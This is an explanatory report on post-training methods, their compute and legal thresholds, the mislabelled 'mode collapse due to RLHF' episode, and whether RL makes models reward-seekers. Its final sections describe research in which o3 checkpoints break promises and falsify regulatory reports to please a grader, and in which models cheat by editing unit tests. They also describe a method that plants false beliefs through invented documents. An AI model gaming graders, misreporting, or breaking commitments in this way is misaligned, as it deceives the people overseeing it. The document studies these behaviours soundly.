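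*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes training that has the same purpose as preference fine-tuning but takes place during pretraining. In its most successful method, an automatic scorer rates each piece of pretraining text, for toxicity, for example, and the developer puts a "good" or "bad" marker before it. The model learns to predict both kinds of text, and the developer later includes the "good" marker in the prompt. This method isn't RLHF even in the broad sense, because nobody judges the model's own outputs.

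| Procedure | Post-training by time? | By purpose? | By method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on example answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removing harmful text before pretraining | No | Yes | No |
| Mid-training on selected text | Disputed | Partly | No |
| Further next-token training on medical articles | Yes | Yes, for medical uses | No |
| Marking pretraining text as good or bad | No | Yes | No |
| RL on next-token prediction | Yes, if the base model is finished | Doubtful | Yes |
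| On-policy distillation | Yes | Yes | Not among the three |
| Quantization without further training | It is not training | Yes | No |

### Three recipes

Even within the undisputed part of post-training, recipes differ in the order of their stages and the source of their data. These are the stages of two influential open recipes and of a pattern that became common in 2026, as Lambert describes them.

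| Stage | Tülu 3 (2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Merged specialists (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SFT on about 1 million examples | SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples | General SFT |
| 2 | DPO on about 1 million preference pairs | RLVR until scores stop improving | More SFT and extensive RL, separately for each specialist |
| 3 | RLVR on about 10,000 prompts | SFT on about 800,000 selected samples | On-policy distillation into one model |
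| 4 | None | RL with verifiable rewards and reward models | None |

Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, follows the same order of stages as InstructGPT but needs far less human writing. Most of its SFT examples came from other models, including GPT-4o. The RL stage was small and used only mathematics prompts, but the model kept its abilities on a broad range of other tasks.

R1's training had four stages, alternating between SFT and RL. The first stage was SFT on heavily filtered samples from R1-Zero, an earlier model that DeepSeek had trained with RL. The third was SFT on data from rejection sampling on the partly trained model, about three quarters of it reasoning problems and the rest general queries. Both SFT stages therefore depended on text from models that RL had already changed.

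In the 2026 pattern, developers train specialist models for areas such as coding or mathematics, then use them as teachers for a single model. The Chinese company Xiaomi was the first to document the modern version, in its report on MiMo-V2-Flash. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten. Lambert describes these recipes as having more breadth and less depth, because developers train more models but fewer successive versions of one model. Laboratories disagree about these recipes. GLM-5, for example, goes through three stages of RL before its distillation.

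It is unclear whether to say that a model made by merging specialists "was trained with RL". Its skills come from rewards that the specialists received, but in the distillation stage it learns to match their probabilities. If the coding specialist learned to write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, the final model could learn to do the same without being rewarded for a passed test.

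### How much of the computation is post-training

For InstructGPT, PPO took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. According to Lambert, R1's RL took 147,000 GPU hours and pretraining its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, took 2.8 million, so RL was about 5% of the total. A GPU hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.

Post-training's share depends on where it begins. If the last 5% of the pretraining hours had been mid-training, counting those 140,000 hours as post-training would raise its share from about 5% to almost 10%.

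GPU hours also aren't the same as mathematical operations, which regulators count. Chips often spend more of their time waiting when a model generates text than during pretraining. If R1's chips had run at 40% of their peak speed in pretraining and 10% in RL, RL would have taken 5% of the hours but only 1.3% of the operations. (These two speeds are only for illustration.)

Few developers publish figures for larger RL runs, but the Allen Institute for AI did. Its RL run for Olmo 3.1, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, according to Lambert. That is roughly 150,000 GPU hours, slightly more than the RL for R1. By 2026, a single experiment on scaling up RL could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours, or up to two thirds of the GPU time used for all of R1's RL.

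These figures support Lambert's view that RL is taking a growing share of computation, but they don't show its share in the strongest models of 2026, whose developers haven't released full details of their training.

### Does post-training only bring out existing ability?

Post-training used only a small share of the computation in early recipes, which suggested that it can't teach a model much. *LIMA* (2023) expressed this idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

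Lambert rejects that version but defends a related one, the elicitation theory, which holds that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behavior already latent in the base model. He compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, which a team keeps for the season while improving almost everything around it. His main example is OLMoE, a small open model. Its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 in the second version, which used new post-training but left most of the pretraining unchanged.

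OLMoE shows that a base model can have much more potential than its first chatbot version reveals. But some of the improvement could have come from what the model learned from the new training data, rather than from abilities it already had. The phrase "most of the pretraining" also allows for a change in mid-training, which only some definitions count as post-training.

Lambert objects to the superficial version because a few thousand examples improve scores on chat tests but don't always help with harder skills. RL on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long reasoning, and its scores then rise on other reasoning tests too.

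RL can produce large improvements. Liu and colleagues compare R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a chatbot built on the same base model. They also compare Magistral Small, from the French company Mistral, with the model it started from. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | Magistral Small before RL | Magistral Small after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
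| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 71.0% | 32.2% | 65.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 22.7% | 46.4% |

Scores also keep rising as developers use more computation for RL. OpenAI reported in 2024 that the accuracy of o1, its first reasoning model, rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that computation. Olmo 3.1 was still improving when its developers had to stop the RL run.

A higher score after RL doesn't show that the model gained a new ability, because RL may only have elicited one it already had. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If RL raises its success rate to 90%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem. A better test is whether RL lets the model solve problems that the base model fails even in a very large number of attempts. Zhu and colleagues found instead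 that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on correct answers reduced the number of problems it could solve in many attempts, though this result covers only one small model and one way of training.

The dispute also depends on what counts as an existing ability. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. In practice, nobody could have obtained the solution from the base model, even though RL arguably only made existing steps more reliable. RL has to start from something the model sometimes does, but as the model improves, it begins to sample answers that it almost never gave before, and training can build on those.

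Liu and colleagues say researchers still debate how far RLVR extends a model's reasoning beyond what it learned in pretraining. Lambert now expects the elicitation theory to hold only for lighter post-training, such as specializing a model for one task, and not for the recipes that use the most compute. That seems reasonable, because a few thousand SFT examples leave little room for new abilities, while months of RL in varied environments leave much more.

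### Which operations the law counts

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of a "frontier model", which both define as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

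Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ for RL. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model is a frontier model under both states' laws. If only pretraining counted, the model would be 20% below the threshold. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also points out that post-training can push a model over the threshold when pretraining alone does not. Because the laws add up compute from every training stage, nobody has to decide whether mid-training is pretraining or post-training.

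The European Union has a lower threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Pretraining alone took eight times that many for the model in the example, so counting the RL doesn't change whether it exceeds the threshold.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains in much more detail what to count. The general rule for systemic risk is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

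| Computation | California and New York | EU guidelines, for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, SFT and RL updates | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | Not spelled out | Counted |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges | Not spelled out | Counted |
| Training the teachers used in distillation | Not spelled out | Need not be counted |
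| Training reward models and value functions | Not spelled out | Need not be counted |
| Evaluations that don't improve the model | Not spelled out | Need not be counted |

The rule about discarded samples is important for rejection sampling. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for generating all 100. By a common estimate, generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6. If all the samples have the same length, generation takes 100 × 2 = 200 units of compute and training takes 10 × 6 = 60. Counting only the training would leave out more than three quarters of the total.

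The exception for distillation matters for the merged specialists of 2026. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain a base model and 5 × 10²³ to train each of ten specialists with RL. If the developer merges the specialists by averaging their parameters, the count is 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold. If the developer instead uses 10²⁴ operations to distill them into one model, a plain reading of the annex excludes the specialists' RL and gives 9 × 10²⁴, which is under the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. An earlier version of New York's law had a separate provision on distillation, but Cooley notes that the amended law removed it.

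When one company pretrains a model and another adds the RL, the EU guidelines treat the second company as a provider with its own obligations if its modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. In the first example, the second company would become a provider, because 3 × 10²⁵ is 37.5% of 8 × 10²⁵. A company that had added R1's RL to DeepSeek's base model would almost certainly not become one, because that RL took only about 5% of the original GPU hours.

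California's definition of a "frontier developer" seems to require that the developer itself used more than 10²⁶ operations. On that reading, neither company in the example would be a frontier developer, even though together they made a frontier model. One could also read the law as counting the original training run toward the second company's total, since the count for a modified model includes that run.

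EU law does, for other purposes, distinguish pretraining from later work. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) quotes a definition of a large pretraining run as the one that builds the model's general capabilities, and says that "fine-tuning for specialisation or other post-training enhancements" may follow it. This defines pretraining by its purpose, which fits R1 poorly because RL greatly improved R1's general reasoning.

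Estimates near a threshold are also uncertain. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so the true value behind an estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁶ could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.4 × 10²⁶. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the EU, discusses the difficulty of verifying declared training runs and finding undeclared ones. California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the state's definitions by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered and whether developers can tell before training begins. RL makes it harder for developers to tell in advance, since they may continue training for as long as scores keep rising.

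### Training in two system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a model and its safety tests. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published cards for their newest models within two days of each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same parameters but different safeguards. The excerpts below are the descriptions of training near the start of each card, including Anthropic's short section on crowd workers.

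| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public internet text, public and private datasets, and text from other models | "Diverse datasets", with filtering to reduce personal information |
| Training after pretraining | "Rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" | RL that trains the model to reason before it answers |
| Stated aim | An assistant whose behavior matches the values in Claude's constitution | Better reasoning, and following OpenAI's policies |
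| Role of people | Preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing | Not described |

OpenAI describes post-training by its method, which includes RL, while Anthropic describes it by its purpose. Anthropic used RL too, although this description doesn't say so. A later part of Anthropic's card discusses reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the developer didn't intend) and lying in RL environments.

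Neither description identifies the training algorithm or the source of the reward. Anthropic's "preference selection" could mean PPO with a reward model, DPO, or a reward model used only to filter answers. The rewards in OpenAI's RL could have come from unit tests, an AI judge or a model of human preferences. The descriptions also don't state the order of the stages, how much computation each used, or whether the final model learned from specialists. Without these facts, a reader can't tell which findings about PPO, DPO or RLVR apply to the model.

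California's law doesn't require them either. A developer's transparency report must include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The EU requires developers to document the training process and computation for regulators, but they only have to publish a summary of the training content.

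OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train it. If they were Nvidia H100s running at half their peak speed, 100,000 of them would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. Estimating the actual total would also require knowing the type of chip, its efficiency and how long it ran, and the total still wouldn't show how much of the training was RL.

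## A finding attributed to RLHF in a model trained another way

In November 2022, a writer using the name janus posted "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF" on LessWrong. The post described text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that often gave almost the same answer each time someone repeated a question. Janus attributed this to RLHF, but OpenAI had trained the model with supervised fine-tuning. Readers then, as now, often had to guess how OpenAI had trained a model, and this wrong guess spread widely. The post's title is now "Mysteries of mode collapse."

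"Mode collapse" is an older term for a failure in which image-generating networks produce only a few kinds of picture. Janus used it for a strong bias towards particular completions and patterns in text.

### What janus observed

Janus compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. Given the question "are bugs real?", davinci continued in many different ways, while text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer, often giving its next token a probability above 99%. It replied almost the same way to "Are AIs real?"

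At first janus suspected that the model had learned a stock response to controversial questions, but that didn't explain the fiction it wrote. When janus had it continue a joke story, in the style of the 4chan forum, about a lawyer working for Google's chatbot LaMDA, the narrator kept leaving just as the story was getting started. OpenAI's training data probably contained few stories of this kind.

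Another test prompted the models for a random integer between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight peak at 42, but text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than other numbers. Across similar prompts, its most likely number had a probability of about 10% to 70%, compared with about 1% if every number were equally likely. When the prompt described the number as a roll of a fair die, the highest number was the most likely. The bias mostly disappeared when the prompt looked like a Python programming session, and text-davinci-002's probabilities were then more even than davinci's.

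Some people suggested to janus that the model was just behaving like a base model at a low temperature. At temperature T, the sampling software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference to the answers about bugs, and at 1.9 they soon broke down into nonsense.

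Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 0.01%. At temperature 1.9, the most likely token falls to 39%, but the sensible alternatives rise to only 10%, while the nonsense rises to 51%. Raising the temperature can restore the base model's variety only if the probabilities of the sensible alternatives are still far enough above those of the nonsense.

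Janus also edited answers partway through and let the model continue. After most small changes, the answer returned to the same conclusion, that each individual must decide whether bugs are real. Janus called such endings attractors and found none like them in the base model.

### The correction

Later that month, janus added a notice to the post after several credible sources said that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002. The post's observations didn't depend on the name of the method, but janus removed "due to RLHF" from the title and told readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the post named RLHF as the model's training.

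OpenAI's model index for researchers called the method FeedME. It was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. People disagree about whether to call such training RL, but unlike the method in the InstructGPT paper, it uses neither PPO nor a reward model.

Janus couldn't remember how the assumption had become unquestioned. For months, janus had discussed the model's odd behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, none of whom objected. Janus suspected that this silence, from people who seemed likely to know, had been mistaken for confirmation.

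RLHF also seemed to explain the behavior. Pretraining teaches a model to spread its probability as widely as the data require, while RL tends to concentrate probability on the outputs that score best. But fine-tuning on selected samples can also narrow a model, if labelers give a 7 to a stock reply more often than to other replies. If either method could have produced the narrow outputs, they were weak evidence of which one OpenAI had used.

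OpenAI's naming made the mistake easy. In January 2022, OpenAI announced that "InstructGPT" models were now the default for its customers, and mentioned only in a footnote that these models were trained differently from those in the paper. In a later exchange, *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, one participant calls this a definitive case of lying. Another replies that OpenAI didn't explicitly lie, but that the documentation was easy to misread and the company did little to clear up the confusion. The footnote supports the second view. Still, the first participant fairly challenges others to name anyone who read the documentation correctly before the index came out.

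Despite the correction, RLHF could still have played an indirect role. Asked which models had written the samples rated 7 out of 7, Jan Leike of OpenAI said the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. Leike didn't say how OpenAI had trained those models. If some had been through RLHF and already had these habits, text-davinci-002 could have copied them through ordinary fine-tuning. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on gwern.net, describes the same process on a larger scale, in which models that never had RLHF became repetitive because their developers trained them on ChatGPT's output.

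### The comparison with text-davinci-003

Soon afterwards, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which provided a natural test case. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained it with PPO against a reward model based on human comparisons. In March 2023, the LessWrong post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compared text-davinci-003 with text-davinci-002 and a base model. The post came from Conjecture, the company where janus had done the original work.

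The comparison used entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

If the 101 integers from 0 to 100 are equally likely, the entropy is 6.66 bits. If 97 has a probability of 70% and the other numbers share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.87 bits.

Two of the prompts came from janus: a plain question and answer, and a chat with an AI assistant. Two new ones imitated a Python session and a command line about to print a random number. On the plain question, text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97, but text-davinci-003 did not. Across the four prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the fine-tuned models. The estimates were rough because OpenAI's service didn't provide the probabilities of all tokens.

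The post reports that the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models on another prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random". It adds that this result is weaker than hoped, because text-davinci-002 didn't seem to answer with a number from 0 to 100. The post first used davinci as the base model, but commenters pointed out that OpenAI had built both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from code-davinci-002. The author switched to code-davinci-002 and replied that this changed little, except that davinci had by far the lowest entropy on one prompt and code-davinci-002 did on none. Janus had also used davinci, but had noted that code-davinci-002 usually gave very similar random numbers.

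The post also includes ten continuations of the lawyer story from davinci. Somebody left in six of them, and three other continuations got stuck repeating themselves. So the abrupt exit wasn't unique to the fine-tuned model, although these samples used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model's outputs more alike.

One commenter objected that a model's whole answers can be alike even when the entropy of the next token is high. The example was a story janus had heard from Paul Christiano. In the story, OpenAI researchers accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and whatever prompt they gave it, the text ended up describing a wedding party. Such a model could have many ways to word each sentence and still always end up describing a wedding party.

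A model that always told the same wedding story but made 20 choices between two equally likely synonyms could produce about a million different texts, for an entropy of 20 bits. A second model that picked one of 1,000 plots at random but had only one way of writing each would have an entropy of about 10 bits. By this measure the first model is more varied, although a reader would find the second more varied.

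The same commenter had the impression, without measuring it, that text-davinci-003 was much narrower than text-davinci-002 at poetry and kept producing greeting-card verse whatever the request. The follow-up's author had tried to measure similarity of meaning with OpenAI's embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, but gave up when the embeddings of similar completions were far apart.

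The follow-up argued that RLHF's KL penalty should keep a model's entropy close to the base model's, but acknowledged that the mathematical bound might be too loose to matter. A penalty as small as InstructGPT's could easily make it too loose. The comparison also had more than one variable, since OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-003 on demonstrations before PPO and may have used FeedME too.

The correction removed one piece of evidence against RLHF, but other evidence remained. The wedding parties came from a model trained with RL against a learned reward, and the follow-up added a result from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which the model trained with RLHF gave poorly calibrated probabilities.

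### Which stage reduces variety

To separate the effects of different methods, researchers need versions of one model from successive stages of training. In an early comparison of this kind, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, 2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

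The PPO model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but a measure of logical contradiction showed no clear difference. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after PPO. Picking the best of 16 SFT summaries with the same reward model didn't have this effect, so the reward model alone couldn't explain it. A stronger KL penalty reduced variety further, contrary to what the argument about entropy suggests.

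The study is good evidence that PPO can reduce variety further after SFT. However, on general instructions Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between the two, perhaps because their measures work better on short texts. They also compared PPO only with SFT, so the results can't show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did include the base model. They had successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 continue poems, and scored variety by how much the continuations differed in meaning. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so SFT removed more than half of the original variety and DPO removed about half of what was left. The paper calls the DPO stage "RLHF", although that stage used no PPO.

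Part of the cause may lie in the preferences themselves. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had scored as equally correct, and found that the raters tended to consider a response more helpful if a base model thought it more likely. They call this typicality bias. If the reward includes α times the logarithm of a response's probability under the reference model π₀, the best policy becomes

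π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · exp(r(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where r is now the response's true quality. Suppose two jokes are equally good, the reference model tells them 60% and 40% of the time, and γ is 5. The best policy tells the first joke 88% of the time. PPO and DPO share this optimum, so the bias affects both. It can't directly explain the larger drop at SFT, which doesn't train on preferences.

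In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. Think writes out its reasoning, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. The table shows how much the variety of meaning in each version's outputs changed, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
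|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training in the same order but lost their variety at different stages. Think's SFT data came from only two teacher models. Instruct started from Think's SFT version and had another round of SFT on answers from a broader set of sources, which recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore point to the composition of the data as the reason for the difference. But they didn't vary the data alone, and retraining an already narrowed model may have its own effects.

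*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also finds that SFT does not inherently make a model's output less varied. Some models start out with more variety than the target data and others with less, and fine-tuning can bring either kind closer to the target.

RL-Zero shows that RL need not remove much variety, but it is weak evidence that RL is harmless. Its variants answered 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics questions correctly on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. We would expect a model that has changed little to keep its variety. Instruct's RLVR stage removed far more variety, equal to 37% of the base model's on the same test. None of the three versions went through narrow RLHF, so the study can't show how PPO on human preferences compares.

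Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

The Olmo results also support the objection about token entropy. In creative writing, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of whole outputs differently.

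### The prompt and the training signal

Part of the narrowness depends on how people prompt the model, as janus found with the Python session. Zhang and colleagues asked for five responses with a probability for each, instead of one response at a time. With this prompt, Tülu 3 kept a variety score of about 30% after DPO, nearly three times its score with the ordinary prompt. The model could still write varied poems after training, although training had made them less likely.

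Chat software puts markers around a user's message. Yun, An and colleagues find in *The Price of Format* that these chat templates also make answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at high temperatures. This complicates comparisons between training stages. In *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), for instance, the base model receives plain prompts while its later versions receive chat templates, so a difference between them may come partly from the format. That paper describes the loss of variety as "widely attributed to RLHF", but the model it tests went through SFT, DPO and RLVR.

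In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to prefer one side on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favors individual choice and one that favors the group. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made the chosen side increasingly dominant, including on topics absent from training. With SFT, models picked that side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty also made models harder to steer towards the other side.

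The model became worse at following even explicit instructions to answer from the other side. In most of these failures, it could no longer identify which answer matched the instruction. Further training on that task alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the model's new default.

In this experiment's unusual version of RLHF, Dierking and colleagues chose the preferred answers themselves instead of collecting new human judgments. Because each question had only two options, they calculated the expected reward exactly instead of having the model learn by trial and error from sampled answers. They tested RLHF on only one model and DPO on another, and their measures of training pressure aren't comparable across methods, so the experiment can't rank the three. It does show that a one-sided training signal can narrow a model under any of them, including the supervised fine-tuning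 that OpenAI used for text-davinci-002.

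## Safety arguments that depend on which definition is meant

Outsiders were wrong about text-davinci-002 because they didn't know how OpenAI had trained it. Even when everyone knows the training method, an argument about AI safety can go wrong if a word such as "RL" changes meaning between premises. This happens in arguments that RLHF makes models pursue reward, that imitation is safer than RLHF, and that RLHF does or doesn't solve the problem of giving an AI system the right objective.

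### Does RLHF produce reward-seekers?

A reward-seeker chooses actions because it expects them to score well with whatever grades them. It behaves as its developers want for as long as the grader rewards what they want, and may behave very differently once the two come apart. The argument that RLHF produces such models is short:

1. RL produces reward-seekers.
2. RLHF is RL.
3. So RLHF produces reward-seekers.

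Some people think the first premise follows from the definition of RL, since RL maximizes reward. Others treat it as a tendency that researchers have observed in certain models.

| Premise | Property it needs | Methods with that property |
|---|---|---|
| RL produces reward-seekers, by definition | An objective of maximizing expected reward | PPO, GRPO, and also DPO, whose loss comes from the same objective |
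| RL produces reward-seekers, as an observed tendency | Scores for the model's own attempts at many tasks where it helps to think about the grader | Large-scale RL on programming and agent tasks |
| RLHF is RL | Scores for the model's own attempts, based on human judgments | PPO against a reward model, repeated rejection sampling, but not DPO on fixed pairs |

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued against the version that relies on the definition. In a policy-gradient method, the reward is a number that multiplies the parameter update. The model needn't receive that number as an input or represent it in any way. Suppose a model writes a sorting function that passes its tests. The update makes that function more likely, but it could do so by strengthening any of three habits that would have earned the same reward: writing correct code, making tests pass, or working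 out what the grader checks.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. A reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza, for example, would choose the reward over the pizza if it could have only one. The update rule doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent.

The writer gwern objected to Turner's essay, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts this objection, which is clearest for programs that plan. A chess program that assigns 1 to a win and searches for the move with the highest expected result chooses moves by their reward. In September 2023, Turner added a note to the essay limiting its claim to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE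 and PPO. These methods still include the usual algorithms for RLHF.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate what the training algorithm optimizes from what the trained policy pursues. PPO adjusts the model's parameters to increase reward. Turner is right that the definition of RL doesn't tell us whether the resulting model pursues reward. But Turner's argument doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely, since training may strengthen it along with other habits.

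### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training, came from an RL run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

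A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about each party's wishes. They didn't just state the wishes in the prompt, because models can recognize this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 decided that a stated conflict between the grader's and users' preferences was a test, and wrote its code in the style the users preferred.

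Instead, they fine-tuned the model on invented memos, news articles and papers that presented a false claim as true. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, which described these preferences but never showed an AI model acting on them.

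The documents had to set two parties against each other because an earlier, one-party version of the test had failed. In that version, a model built to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and started using list comprehensions. A shift towards one party's preference was therefore weak evidence that the model cared about that party.

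To measure which party the model followed, the researchers compared how often the two copies used comprehensions:

gap = logit(rate when the grader wants them and users don't) − logit(rate when users want them and the grader doesn't)

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. They repeated this for three choices of coding style and every pairing of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law), which took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

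Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor against each of the three other parties grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps in pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, because that should have affected every pairing. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but mixed on two of the other sets.

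The task about promises also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish its assignment only by using that tool. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
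|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In a second test, the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports. The difference was again small early in training and large late. So the late checkpoint could be honest, but its honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with RLVR until they cheated by editing their unit tests. On short Python problems, the average shift in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models had learned something more general than how to edit tests.

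This is good evidence that RL can increase reward-seeking, but the trend over time comes from one run of one model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked well on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their own documents to work, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous.

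RL isn't necessary for reward-seeking either. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to build a model that tried to please graders. They had gpt-oss-120b act on a grader's behalf, kept the runs in which it did so, and rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the grader appeared to be its own goal. On short Python problems, the fine-tuned model's use of comprehensions shifted 81 percentage points toward the grader's preference when the grader and users disagreed. Developers therefore can't rule out reward-seeking just because they used only SFT.

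### Why variety could favor reward-seeking

A model has to learn a separate habit for each kind of task if each habit works for only one kind, whereas thinking about the grader could help with all of them. *Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy model in which each attempt at a task is either reward-seeking or not. Both approaches improve with practice, and training makes the more successful one more common. Learning on one task also partly carries over to others.

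For example, suppose that an increase in reward-seeking on one task carries over to every other task at a tenth of its strength, and that local skills don't carry over at all. With 101 tasks, each task gets its own push towards reward-seeking plus a tenth of the push from each of the other 100, for a total of 11 times the push it would get alone. Local skills improve no faster than they would with a single task. If thinking about the grader gives better results at the start, it can become the dominant strategy before local skills catch up, even if it was very rare at first.

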